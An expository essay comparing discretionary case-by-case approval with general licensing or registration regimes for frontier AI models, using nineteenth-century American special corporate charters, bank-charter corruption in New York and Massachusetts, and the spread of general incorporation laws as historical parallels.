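# Case-by-case approval versus general licensing regimes for frontier AI systems

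## The two designs and how they differ

A government can regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, through case-by-case approval or general licensing. Under case-by-case approval, an authority decides separately on each model, developer or customer before it may go ahead. Under general licensing, anyone who meets published conditions may go ahead, sometimes after registering. Statutes often define frontier models by the computation used to train them, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. American legislatures faced the same choice between designs over corporations in the nineteenth century, and governments have faced it over banks, medicines and construction in wetlands.

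In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public use, ten days after an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile enacted general rules for frontier developers, so American companies are now subject to both designs.

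### What a licence does and what a charter did

A licence is an official's permission for particular people to do something that a statute forbids to everyone else, such as selling a new drug or filling a marsh. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, given under a statute and open to review in court, to do what the statute would otherwise forbid. A document with all of these features counts as a permit even if it is called a certificate or a registration. An informal request that a company hold back a model would not count, even if it works like a licence in practice, because it need not have a statute behind it and may leave no order for a court to review.

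A corporate charter conferred a privilege. Merchants could trade without one, but only the state could create a legal person able to own property, sue and outlive its founders. A special charter was an individual act of a legislature or crown that created one corporation and set its powers and duties. Early charters often also granted an exclusive right to some trade. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, writes that the charters of medieval guilds and the first trading companies kept others out, and that the ruler took a share of the gains through taxes and political benefits.

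Promoters who were refused a charter could usually carry on as a partnership, with their own fortunes at risk, whereas a developer that is refused a licence has an expensive model it is not allowed to sell.

Charters and licenses can still be compared. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, includes charters in its definition of "license", along with permits, certificates and registrations. A better reason is that in both cases an official controls something private people badly want, and the state can grant it case by case or on terms open to all. Whether applicants bribe, queue or just file a form depends far more on that choice than on whether lawyers call the grant a permission or a privilege. The comparison is weaker on harm, because courts could dissolve a harmful corporation, but nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded its weights,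 the numbers that make it up.

### The scale between them

Biber and Ruhl sort permits by whether the activity is lawful by default. Under a "general" permit, the activity is lawful until the agency withdraws its approval, and under a "specific" permit, it is unlawful until the agency approves it. *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), the Administrative Conference of the United States' official advice to federal agencies, uses the same terms and recognises hybrids. For AI, it helps to distinguish four positions on the scale from general to specific.

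At one end, officials grant permission case by case at their discretion, meaning they are free to decide without a published test. Special charters worked this way. Critics say American policy did too in the summer of 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

When a regulator grants individual permission against a published test, it still decides on every applicant, but the applicant knows what it has to show and can argue that a refusal was wrong. Regulators approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors this way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the AI version "approval regulation" and consider requiring approval before training, before the release of weights, or before the developer opens an API, the interface through which customers use a model that stays on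 the developer's computers.

General permission with registration is further along the spectrum. The authority sets the conditions once for everyone, and an entrant who meets them files the paperwork and starts. Examples include general incorporation laws, which let anyone form a corporation this way, and "notice of intent" systems in environmental law, where a builder tells the agency its plans and proceeds unless the agency moves to stop it.

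General rules that require no permission are at the far end. They bind the developer whether or not it has filed anything. The three state laws fall roughly into this group, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The difference from registration matters when something goes wrong. An agency that has issued a general permit can withdraw it or call in one project for closer scrutiny. If there is no permit to withdraw, the authority has to prove a breach or find some other power to act.

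Case-by-case approval covers both kinds of individual permission, and a general licensing regime covers registration and bare rules. A regime can also change from one design to the other over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval before starting. Biber and Ruhl note that an agency can lengthen its form gradually, but at some point a court may treat its review of a filing as an individual order, which carries different procedural duties. If a registry's staff start to scrutinise the filings they receive, it could become an approval regime without a vote to make it one.

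### Six questions to put to any regime

Two regimes at the same point on the scale can still differ considerably in practice. The following questions cover most of the differences, and they apply equally well to bank charters and model releases.

- What does the authority authorise: a model, a developer or a customer? Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. One reason to take that seriously comes from the policy researcher Helen Toner, who points out, in remarks on the site of the AI policy group Encode, that many of the most worrying risks arise from how companies use models internally. A gate at release misses those.
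- Is the test published? The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the June executive order, number 14409, calls for a classified benchmark to determine which models come under its pre-release review. Officials may apply a secret test quite consistently. Outsiders just have no way to know.
- Who decides? It may be a legislature, an agency or a president's staff. It may also be a private body: Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license competing firms to check developers against them.
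- How long does it take? Dean Ball argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that developers depend on the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. On that account a six-month review, unremarkable for a medicine, could consume most of a model's commercial life.
- Who can appeal? An applicant may want to challenge a refusal, and a neighbour or rival may want to challenge an approval. A regime can give either right without the other.
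- What oversight follows entry? This covers reports, inspections, expiry dates and the power to suspend. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce rules on their own use, includes licences that lapse unless an authority renews them, so that revoking one means only declining to issue the next.

### One model under four regimes

Suppose that Corran, a fictional company of eighty people, has finished training a frontier model and wants to sell access to it in June.

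Under individual permission at discretion, Corran writes to the responsible office to ask whether its model needs clearance. The office asks for access. Corran's engineers spend three weeks answering questions about safety tests, and nobody can tell them what a good answer would be. Then the office offers a compromise in which forty named customers get the model now and everyone else gets it later. No deadline binds the office, so it can delay at each step while Corran bears the cost. This leads to bargaining, because Corran will offer whatever might end the wait. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration able to hold up a lab's revenue can extract concessions, beginning with some that serve the public and ending with control of speech. Corran might also try to evade the process by describing the new model as an update of an old one, or by hiring somebody who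 knows the office. Executive Order 14409 sets up a similar process, though on paper it is voluntary. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* summarises the order as letting developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and work out with officials which "trusted partners" get the model early.

If the agency instead has a published test, Corran must show that its model makes it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do, an outcome Hadfield uses as an illustration. The company runs its experiments, files a dossier and waits. The agency has ninety days but stops the clock twice to request more data. It refuses the application, giving its reasons, and Corran either appeals or repairs the fault and files again. Delay comes from preparing the dossier and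 from the queue. The two sides now bargain only over what counts as adequate evidence, though a company with more scientists will still tend to win that argument. If the test is a fixed bank of questions, as in part of a Chinese draft standard of 2024 that Hadfield mentions, a developer can evade it by learning the questions and training its model to answer them. Hadfield also notes that a regulator testing a proprietary model from outside has trouble telling whether the developer changed it afterwards.

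With registration, Corran could be selling the same week. Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed such a scheme in July 2023. The developer discloses the size of the model, the computation and data behind it, the tests it ran and what it knows about capabilities and risks. The government keeps the file confidential and imposes no standard the model must meet. Commercial buyers must check that the registration is valid or face penalties themselves, which makes it hard for Corran to skip the filing and puts some pressure on foreign developers to register. Bargaining happens earlier, while officials are drafting the conditions, and a company of eighty people may not have a lobbyist at that stage. Developers can evade the scheme by submitting a thin or false filing, or by keeping a training run just below the threshold.

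Regulators may still have discretion over when to suspend a registration, though. Hadfield describes suspension as an "off-switch", because every buyer checks the register and one entry in it can rapidly halt a model. Unless the law states the grounds for suspension, Corran would face the same uncertainty as under discretionary approval, but after it already has paying customers.

Under general rules that require no permission, Corran publishes a document on how it manages severe risks, launches, and reports serious incidents when they occur. The only delay is the time it takes to comply. Officials may first learn of a dangerous capability from an incident report or a newspaper. Corran is tempted to write a framework so vague that no conduct could breach it, and it starts bargaining once an enforcer contacts it. Biber and Ruhl warn of a version in which a statute forbids so much that everybody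 breaks it and officials choose whom to pursue. Companies then risk prosecution and have no licence they can apply for to protect themselves.

### Rules and discretion

The argument for case-by-case review is that it can respond to facts that the drafters of a rule did not foresee, which are common with AI. Hadfield gives the example of researchers who further trained a public model on insecure computer code. As expected, the model wrote insecure code, but it also recommended a hitman to users unhappy with their spouses. Nobody drafting a statute would have anticipated this, but a reviewer testing the model might discover it and could set conditions specific to that model. Mark and Scher note that the US created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that a society could safely learn the same way from a system more capable than people, though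 they concede that agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

Under general rules, two developers with the same model get the same answer, whichever of them the president likes, and an outsider with a copy of the rules can notice if they don't. The legal scholar Richard Epstein distrusted case-by-case approval so much that he called permitting a "racket". Biber and Ruhl (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, agree that the permit power is vast and easily abused, but they regard most of his attack as a caricature and think general permits answer many of his worries. General permits also cost less to use, which matters most to small firms because learning what an agency wants costs a company of eighty people about as much as a company of eighty thousand. Secrecy adds to small firms' disadvantage. The American review framework was still unpublished in September 2026, and Stan (2026), in *A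 secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read it were the big ones.

Outsiders can check the text of general rules but often cannot check how an agency applies them, because a general permit may produce no hearing and no public decision on any one project. A specific permit normally brings both, along with fuller review in court. A general permit therefore limits an agency's discretion over the companies it regulates but leaves the agency freer from scrutiny by everyone else. In *General Permits* (2016), the environmental lawyers Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette accept the theory behind such permits but say that agencies often abuse them in practice. Discretionary approval in private lacks the advantages of both kinds of permit, since the public sees neither a rule nor a reasoned decision.

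Biber and Ruhl recommend choosing a type of permit according to how much harm an activity can do and how much one instance differs from the next. They favour general permits when both are low, specific permits when both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. Few people arguing about frontier models doubt that the harm could be high, so the choice depends mainly on how much the models differ. One set of conditions could cover every new model if they all raise the same short list of dangers, but if each brings a danger of its own, somebody has to look at each. General permits also save the most effort when thousands of people want to do the same thing, so one of the usual arguments for them is weaker here, where only a handful of companies train frontier models. However, the uncertainty that makes a rule hard to write also makes it hard for an official to decide without one. The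 Foundation for American Innovation thought in June 2026 that the administration itself did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release.

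## Special charters and the corruption they bred

In 1800, most American promoters who wanted a corporation had to persuade politicians to grant them a special charter. The surviving evidence is best for banks, because their charters were valuable enough to cause scandals that led to hearings with sworn testimony.

### How promoters got a charter

In England, promoters petitioned the crown for a charter. The king's law officers examined the proposal, ministers negotiated the terms, and the king granted the charter under his seal, sometimes backed by an act of Parliament. The crown generally wanted something in return. The Bank of England got its charter in 1694 in exchange for lending the government £1.2 million.

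After independence, the state legislatures took over most of the work of granting charters. Sponsors petitioned one of the thirteen legislatures for a charter, which *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill, 1999) calls essentially a private bill. Legislators were used to such requests. They passed many other private and local bills for particular people, groups and towns, according to *States, Not Nation* (The Panorama, 2021).

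In New York in the 1830s, promoters who wanted to open a bank had to petition the legislature, and they often sent a delegation of local citizens to deliver the petition by hand. A banking committee of eight assemblymen decided which petitions to turn into bills. Each bill then went to the full Assembly and then the Senate, and the state's 1821 constitution required the approval of two-thirds of both houses. *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn 2006) uses newspaper reports to follow bank petitions from 1830 to 1837. The Assembly received 535 petitions in that period. Committees reported 236 bills, the Assembly passed 134, and 53 became law.

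About one petition in ten succeeded, though promoters probably did better than this suggests, since a group that failed could try again. The Bank of Rochester got its charter on the third attempt, after its backers hired Thurlow Weed, a lobbyist who later edited the state's main opposition newspaper.

Promoters could also offer a state better terms for a charter. In 1812, a group that wanted to open the Bank of America in New York City promised the state treasury several hundred thousand dollars. It offered $100,000 more if the state chartered no other bank in the city for ten years, and another $100,000 if it chartered none for twenty. The group also offered to lend $1 million for canals and $1 million to farmers. This was open bargaining, not bribery, but the promoters were still offering to pay the state to keep out competitors.

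### What a charter contained

A charter stated the company's purpose, capped its capital and often set a date when its privileges would lapse. Charters for bridges and turnpikes also fixed the tolls and the route, and let the company take private land along it. Bank charters often named the first directors, and many bank and insurance charters removed shareholders' limited liability if the company failed through fraud or incompetence.

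Legislators could make the purpose clause strict or loose. New York chartered a chemical company in 1823 to make acids, paints and dyes, and forbade it to do any banking. A year later, its directors asked for an amendment to let them open a bank. The Manhattan Company, chartered earlier to supply water, had a clause that let it use spare capital for financial business, and it soon became mainly a bank.

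The charter Massachusetts granted the State Bank in 1811 shows how much a legislature could ask for. The state took a third of the bank's $3 million capital, with an option to buy another $1 million of stock. The bank also had to pay an annual tax of half a percent of its paid-in capital.

Individual charters gave legislators control that they would lose under a general rule. They could refuse a promoter who seemed reckless, set conditions for a single company, and revisit the terms when the charter expired. Bodenhorn accepts that protecting the public from bad bankers was one purpose of the system. But the men who won charters had usually shown more skill in politics than in banking, so cautious legislators had good reason to distrust the applicants their own process selected.

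### Venal and systematic corruption

Wallis (2006), in *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, distinguishes two kinds of corruption. Venal corruption is the pursuit of private economic interests through politics, as when a promoter buys a senator's vote. People today usually mean this kind when they call a licensing system corrupt: somebody is paying the officials. In systematic corruption, politicians deliberately restrict entry to a valuable trade so that they can hand out the resulting privileges and bind the recipients to their coalition. For example, a party might keep banks scarce so that it can reward its supporters with bank shares, which is systematic corruption even if no one pays the officials.

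English critics of the crown developed the idea of systematic corruption in the early eighteenth century. By the time of the American Revolution, close to half the members of the House of Commons held government posts or pensions, or sat for districts that the king and his ministers controlled. The critics saw the chartered companies and the national debt as further ways for ministers to buy support. They feared that Parliament could no longer refuse the king anything, which worried them more than any single favour did.

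Wallis considers systematic corruption much more damaging than venal corruption, which he calls "small potatoes" by comparison. A bribed official may let in a firm that should have stayed out, or charge a good firm for entry. But a government that depends on systematic corruption needs entry to stay difficult, because privileges that anyone can have are useless as rewards.

Both kinds depend on scarcity. Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, treats each legislature as the monopoly supplier of charters within its territory. The monopoly was imperfect, since businessmen could form partnerships or take their business to another state, but legislators could strengthen it. New York banned unincorporated banking in 1804, so anyone who wanted to open a bank there needed a charter.

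With few banks and many borrowers, a chartered bank could expect unusually high profits, and investors would pay extra for its shares. Shares in a new New York bank often sold for 10 to 20 percent above their issue price within days. Promoters could therefore bribe legislators by offering them shares at the issue price. Shares made a better bribe than cash because they were worth nothing unless the charter passed. Once a bank was open, its shareholders had a reason to oppose the next one, which kept charters scarce and valuable.

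The first big New York scandal followed this pattern closely. Members of Alexander Hamilton's Federalist Party had opened the Merchants Bank as a partnership in 1803. The legislature, controlled by the rival Republicans, banned unincorporated banking and gave the partners until May 1805 to close. When the partners applied for a charter, six legislators swore that they had been offered up to fifty shares each for their votes, with a promise to buy the shares back at $20 to $25 above the issue price. A legislator offered fifty shares stood to make at least $1,000. The bank got its charter, and a state senator who had helped it was forced to resign.

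### New York: from bribes to party rewards

The Bank of America scandal of 1812 was larger. The bank's proposed capital of $6 million was several times that of any bank in the city. Its Federalist promoters hired two well-connected Republicans, David Thomas and Solomon Southwick, to lobby the Republican-dominated legislature. Bodenhorn (2017) writes in *Opening Access* that the lobbyists offered cash as well as promises of shares. Governor Daniel Tompkins, who opposed new banks, used his constitutional power to send the legislators home for several weeks. When they came back, they passed the charter easily.

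Prosecutors charged several of the bank's agents with bribery, and one went to the penitentiary. Juries acquitted Thomas and Southwick. In the 2006 chapter, Bodenhorn writes that the main witnesses against them, a state senator and the speaker of the Assembly, refused to testify. So there is a conviction for attempted bribery, but no proof that bribes decided the vote. The bank's opponents also had money at stake. Ambrose Spencer, the judge who issued the warrant for Thomas's arrest, acknowledged opposing the new bank because his Manhattan Company shares would probably lose value if it opened.

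Delegates to the constitutional convention of 1821 added the two-thirds requirement hoping to limit bribery. Critics objected that promoters would now have more votes to buy. Three years later, the chemical company's request to become a bank led to another investigation. One of the company's lobbyists gave investigators a list of senators and the sums promised to each, between $500 and $2,000. A company director testified that $50,000 in shares had been set aside for members of the legislature. The Senate's committee cleared every senator, and the Senate punished only its doorkeeper, who admitted extorting money from the company.

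By then Martin Van Buren, the future president, had built a disciplined party organisation that its enemies called the Albany Regency. Its leaders disliked open bribery because it embarrassed the party and enriched people who might owe the party nothing. They found a way of using bank charters that was mostly legal and helped the party more.

Each charter appointed commissioners to sell the new bank's shares. Investors nearly always asked for more shares than there were, and New York let the commissioners choose which investors got them, so they chose party men. Bodenhorn reconstructs how this worked at the Oneida Bank, chartered in 1836, from a Senate investigation that published complete lists of shareholders at three dates.

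The commissioners had local party workers recruit as many loyal subscribers as possible. A subscriber who could not afford shares, or did not want to keep them, signed a pre-printed form that let somebody else advance the first payment and sell the shares. Within days, that person sold them to other Regency men at 2 to 10 percent above the issue price, and the subscriber kept the difference without having put up any money. Mulford Bond, a grocer who got five shares this way, explained to the investigators that he had long been active in local politics.

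The lists show how quickly ownership became concentrated. In August 1836, 632 people held the bank's 4,000 shares. By November there were 226 shareholders, and by February almost three-quarters of the original recipients had sold all their shares. In Bodenhorn's regression on the first distribution, commissioners received about 4.3 times as many shares as other people, and men prominent enough to appear in local histories received about 1.3 times as many as those who were not.

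The regression has no variable for party membership, so the evidence of partisanship comes from the testimony. One commissioner said he had feared the opposition Whigs would "wrest the power of the bank" from its friends. Another reportedly told a shareholder that he would have received no shares if the commissioners had known he meant to vote them himself. But the party's control was incomplete. A leading local Whig received ten shares, bought more on the market, and was running the bank six months later.

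Most recipients made little money. Samuel Beardsley, a former congressman, sold his 25 shares for a profit of about $200. At that rate, the premium on the whole issue was roughly $32,000, spread over several hundred people. Handing out shares this way was a good way to maintain a party, though the individual sums were too small to be a good way to buy votes. The county's six state legislators received ten shares each and all voted for the charter, but they would probably have supported a bank in their own county anyway.

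Something similar to the Oneida case happened at the Jefferson County Bank, where about 500 people subscribed and 36 men ended up with all 12,000 shares. This account is unusually credible because it comes from the state's bank commissioners, whom the Regency itself had appointed.

Bodenhorn's two papers differ on how far party rewards replaced bribes. The 2017 paper accepts a nineteenth-century historian's judgement that nobody tried to bribe a bank charter through the legislature after 1825. Bodenhorn's earlier chapter describes a man charged with bribing an assemblyman in the early 1830s. His lawyer protested that other members had openly taken stock in banks whose charters they had voted on, and the legislators let the accused man go with a reprimand. The chapter also says the Regency's leaders did not enrich themselves, but the later paper lists shares awarded to several of them in 1830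 and 1831, including $3,000 worth for William Marcy, who soon became governor. Party rewards probably became the main use of bank charters, while some private profit continued.

To measure the overlap between politicians and bankers across the state, Bodenhorn matched 2,333 bank directors, share commissioners and successful petitioners to official lists of office-holders. Of the original directors of banks founded in the 1790s, 35 percent served in the state assembly at some point, compared with 21 percent for banks founded in the 1820s. In Bodenhorn's year-by-year series, the share rose again under the Regency, from under 20 percent in 1825 to about 35 percent by 1838.

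These numbers include anyone who ever held office, even men elected long after they joined a bank. Rich men in small towns tended to hold office and join banks. The overlap shows that bankers and legislators came from the same circle, but the hearings are better evidence of what they did for each other.

### Massachusetts: banks for one party

In Massachusetts, the documented problem was exclusion by party. Lu and Wallis (2017), in *Banks, Politics, and Political Parties*, matched the bank presidents and directors listed in the state's published registers for 1790 to 1859 with biographies of state legislators. Until about 1820, men who served in the legislature at some point in their lives accounted for more than 70 percent of the entries. That figure gives extra weight to long-serving bankers. When each new banker is counted once, the share was between 60 and 66 percent before 1810.

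In 1810, the registers listed 68 bankers, of whom 47 were past or future legislators. Thirty-eight of the 47 were Federalists and five were Democratic-Republicans (Jefferson's party). The Democratic-Republicans held about 40 percent of legislative seats in those years, yet Federalist banks outnumbered theirs by roughly five to one.

Even well-connected men were excluded. The Crowninshields, a prominent merchant family in Salem, could not get loans from the town's two Federalist banks, and for years the legislature rejected their petitions to start their own bank. They eventually succeeded. The bank's first president later became Secretary of the Navy, and its second was a sitting justice of the US Supreme Court.

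They succeeded because the Democratic-Republicans won the governorship and both houses in 1811, and then did what they had complained about. The new majority chartered the Crowninshields' bank and the much larger State Bank, whose president and twelve directors were all past or future legislators, eleven of them Democratic-Republicans. The State Bank's committee announced that its benefits should spread as widely as possible "among the friends of the government". The charters of all but one of the existing banks were due to expire in 1812, and the majority refused to renew any of them.

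This is as clear a case of systematic corruption as any in American history. It also shows the danger of putting expiry dates on charters. They let a legislature correct a badly behaved company, but here they also let a new majority threaten to close nearly every bank in the state because the banks' owners had backed the other side.

The Federalists regained enough power in 1812 to renew their banks' charters. They applied the State Bank's terms, including the tax on capital, to every bank rather than abolishing them. Later charters repeated these terms, and an act of 1829 provided that any new privilege for one bank would extend to all. Legislators still voted on each charter, but they no longer designed privileges for particular banks and gradually stopped refusing applicants.

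Lu and Wallis give the tax as one reason this lasted. From 1825 to 1834, it supplied more than 60 percent of Massachusetts's revenue, so even legislators with no interest in banking gained when a new bank opened. New York owned bank stock, which paid better when banks had few competitors, and Pennsylvania sold charters for large fees, so both states gained by keeping charters scarce. In 1830, by Bodenhorn's figures, bank loans came to about $46 per person in Massachusetts, $18 in New York and $14 in Pennsylvania. All three states still used special charters, so the legal form alone cannot explain the difference. How readily each legislature granted charters explains more of it, though Massachusetts also had more commerce and industry for its size.

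Lu and Wallis conclude that party ties loosened partly from a comparison that is weaker than it looks, because its two percentages measure different groups. In the early period, 40 percent of bankers who were also legislators were Federalists, while after 1825, 28 percent of all bankers belonged to the leading parties. As shares of all bankers, the figures are 25 and 28 percent. Party records are missing for many of the earliest legislators, so the true Federalist share was higher than 25 percent, but nobody can say by how much. The lopsided count of banks in 1810 and the disappearance of complaints about exclusion after the 1820s are better evidence that something changed.

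### The defence of special charters

Banks were a small part of what legislatures chartered. New York created only 28 for-profit corporations before 1800, and 13 of them were turnpike companies. In the next decade it created 179, mostly to build roads and bridges or supply water. These companies needed powers over other people's land, so a legislature had good reason to review each route and how the public would benefit. The scandals were concentrated among scarce and lucrative charters, and turnpike charters were seldom scarce or lucrative. The historian James Willard Hurst, whose work Hamill continues, concluded that special charters persisted mainly because of inefficiency and that widespread corruption had little to do with it.

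Legislatures also granted many charters without opposition. A Massachusetts legislative committee reported in 1820 that the state had for several years granted bank charters in "almost all cases of apparent utility". Passing a separate act for each charter is slow and wasteful when legislators approve nearly every request, but it gives nobody much opportunity to sell approval.

The accusers deserve some scepticism too. Much of the evidence against the Regency comes from the *Albany Evening Journal*, whose editor, Weed, openly admitted to buying votes himself. Standards also shifted with party advantage. In 1803 Erastus Root, a Republican congressman, saw nothing wrong with legislators taking shares in a Republican bank, and complained only that the organisers had given away the fifty shares they had promised him. Two years later, he called the Federalists' methods at the Merchants Bank "downright"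 corrupt.

The historian Brian Murphy doubts that the banks themselves were so partisan, since few financiers would turn down a profitable investment for their party. Bodenhorn (2021) replies in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York* that capital was scarce and banks had more applicants than they could lend to, so a banker could favour his own party at little cost. This shows that banks could afford partisan lending, but not how much of it they did. The evidence is much firmer on who received charters and shares than on who received loans.

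Legislatures could also reform parts of the process while keeping special charters. Pennsylvania required new banks to sell every subscriber at least one share and to divide the rest in proportion to what each had asked for, so the commissioners could not hand out shares as favors. In 1837, after the Oneida and Jefferson County affairs, New York ordered that shares in new banks be sold at public auction and limited how many one person could buy. Rules like these would have ended the trade in cheap shares, but the committee of eight could still have decided which towns got a bank and whose petition to ignore. New York never tested the auctions, because its legislature granted no more bank charters and in 1838 opened banking to anyone who met the terms of a general law.

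## How general incorporation laws replaced special charters

Starting in 1811, New York manufacturers could incorporate without a special charter, long before the state's bankers could. Over the next century, every state passed a general incorporation law, and most also banned special charters. States often took these two steps decades apart, and the two may need different explanations.

### The early general laws

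Under New York's act of 1811, founders could form a company without legislative approval by filing a certificate with basic facts about it. The conditions were strict. A company could make only listed goods, such as textiles, glass, metals and paint. Its capital could not exceed $100,000, and it expired after 20 years. It could have at most nine directors, who had to own shares and live in the state. The act changed who could get a charter more than it changed the terms. *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt 2017) finds that the act's terms closely resembled those of the special charters New York had recently granted to manufacturers.

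Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois passed similar laws between 1812 and 1824, but all three had repealed them by 1833. Nobody ever used New Jersey's law, according to Hamill.

Pennsylvania followed in 1836 with a law for companies that made iron with coke or mineral coal. It set a minimum capital of $100,000, and the governor could withhold approval if he doubted that the business was lawful or that the investors had paid in their money. Connecticut's act of 1837 covered manufacturing, mining and "any other lawful business", and set no limit on a company's life. In return, companies had to report to the state every year.

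Most states passed their first lasting general law between 1846 and 1860, and the terms varied widely. Iowa's 1847 law let a single person form a corporation, with no cap on capital and no rules about directors, though the company expired after 20 years. Wisconsin's 1849 law made shareholders liable for all of their company's debts and gave each shareholder one vote, however many shares he owned. Wisconsin dropped both rules in 1858. Jacksonian Democrats, the followers of President Andrew Jackson, controlled both legislatures when these laws passed. Hilt suggests that Democrats in both states distrusted corporate privilege, but that Iowa's tried to dilute it by making corporations common, while Wisconsin's tried to restrain the corporations themselves.

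By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organised territories had a general incorporation law for manufacturers. Only three of these laws still listed the permitted industries, but 11 capped capital and about 20 limited how long a company could exist. (Hilt writes that 24 percent of the laws set such a time limit, but his regional breakdown implies 74 percent.) About half of the laws limited how much a company could borrow, and slightly more than half required annual reports.

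Some of these laws were general only in name. In Mississippi, the governor could "withhold his approval entirely" if he thought it expedient, so promoters still depended on his discretion. Georgia limited its law to "free white citizens" and their associates, and Maryland barred free Black people from forming corporations.

### The constitutional bans

A general law didn't stop legislators from granting special charters. To end the practice, most states had to amend their constitutions. On Hamill's list, Iowa did so first, in 1846, followed by California in 1849, Michigan in 1850, and Indiana and Ohio in 1851. Ohio's ban provided that the legislature "shall pass no special act conferring corporate powers".

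New York's 1846 constitution restricted special charters but allowed them for municipal purposes and wherever the legislature judged that a general law could not achieve a company's aims. Legislators often made that judgment, and in 1872 the governor was still asking for tighter limits on their power to grant charters. Illinois, Wisconsin, Maryland and North Carolina copied the exception, and their legislatures also kept granting special charters. Hamill concludes that only an absolute ban on special charters worked.

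South Carolina relied on measures short of a constitutional ban for longer than any other state. Its 1895 constitution required a two-thirds vote of both houses before anyone could introduce a bill for a special charter. An 1897 statute sent most applicants to the secretary of state instead. Legislators still granted a few special charters in most years until the state adopted a constitutional ban in 1970.

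### Decades of both systems

By 1875, more than nine in ten states and territories had a general incorporation law, but only 18 of 47 had banned special charters. The share with bans passed half in 1889 and three-quarters in 1907. Seven north-eastern states, including New York and Massachusetts, never adopted a full ban.

Hamill and a team of students searched the published laws of every state that still allowed special charters and found 19,998 granted between 1875 and 1996. States granted about 500 a year from 1875 to 1886 and about 850 a year from 1887 to 1893, even as more states banned them. The rate then fell to about 400 a year from 1894 to 1903 and about 160 a year from 1904 to 1915. Hamill treats 1904 as the point when special charters began to fade, roughly three decades later than Hurst had thought.

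These totals include towns, railways and banks as well as ordinary businesses. Hamill did not count incorporations under general laws. The totals therefore show how much chartering legislatures still did, but not what share of new companies received special charters.

The overlap was also longer in some states than Hamill reports, because Hilt found eight early general laws missing from her list. Hamill names 14 states that moved from special charters to general laws within five years. By Hilt's dates, the change took about 13 years in Michigan, 16 in Missouri and 17 in Arkansas. Georgia's overlap grows from 15 years to more than 40.

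Butler collects counts from several state histories that do compare the two routes:

| Place and period | Special charters | Under general laws |
|---|---|---|
| New York, manufacturers, 1840–45 | 9 | 69 |
| Wisconsin, 1848–71 | 1,130 | 143 |
| New Jersey, 1858–75 | 1,455 | 361 |
| New England, all companies, 1863–75 | 2,390 | 2,185 |
| New England, manufacturing and mining only, 1863–75 | 1,120 | 2,016 |

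Manufacturers in New York and New England mostly incorporated under general laws, but in Wisconsin and New Jersey, special charters outnumbered general incorporations by at least four to one.

Some promoters had to seek special charters because many general laws excluded banks and railways. But many ordinary businesses that could have incorporated by filing a certificate also went to the legislature, usually because a special charter gave them better terms. It could let a company raise more capital or borrow more than the general law allowed. Some charters exempted companies from state and local taxes, or from reports that would have identified their shareholders. Directors also had reason to prefer special charters, since several general laws made directors liable for certain company debts and most special charters did not.

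Promoters also thought a special charter was safer. A hostile legislature could change the terms for every general-law company with one amendment, but would have to pass many separate acts to do the same to companies with their own charters. Special charters carried prestige, which helped sell shares. Some lawyers kept using the procedure they knew.

Butler thinks legislators profited from keeping both routes open. In this view, they gave small firms a basic charter to quieten complaints, and kept the general law restrictive so that larger firms would still pay for a special charter. The capital caps fit this theory well. But New Jersey's legislature made its general law more attractive in 1849, which is hard to explain if it wanted to sell special charters. Hamill puts more weight on inertia and the lack of other ways to regulate some industries. Legislatures used charters to govern cities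 and railways until general municipal laws and federal regulation took over. Both explanations are consistent with the counts, which don't include what anyone paid.

### Why legislatures gave up the power

Legislators gained from deciding who could have a charter, so it is surprising that they ever opened incorporation to others. Historians have offered at least four explanations.

The explanation that goes back furthest starts with the trade disputes before the War of 1812. The federal Embargo Act of 1807 cut off British goods and gave American manufacturers an opening. New York had chartered only three manufacturing companies before 1809, but it chartered 25 in the next two years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law*, by the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, argues that the state passed the 1811 act to encourage particular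 industries. The act mainly listed goods that Americans had imported from England.

In 1814, New York passed another general law, for companies that fitted out privateers, private warships with government permission to capture enemy vessels. According to the preamble, the state wanted to help "patriotic citizens" fight the British. Any company formed under the law would expire a year after the war ended. Bainbridge found no evidence that anyone formed one, perhaps because the law came late in the war and shipowners already used partnerships. Still, the two acts show that legislators first used general incorporation as a subsidy for favoured trades. This explains the narrow lists and the dates of the first laws, but it explains little about the bans of the 1840s.

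Opposition to special charters arose because kings and early legislatures habitually gave them to political favourites, according to Lamoreaux and Novak's *Introduction* to a book on corporations and American democracy. In the 1830s, Jacksonian Democrats demanded general laws so that everyone could incorporate on equal terms. One of them was Martin Van Buren, whose own party organisation had rewarded supporters with bank shares.

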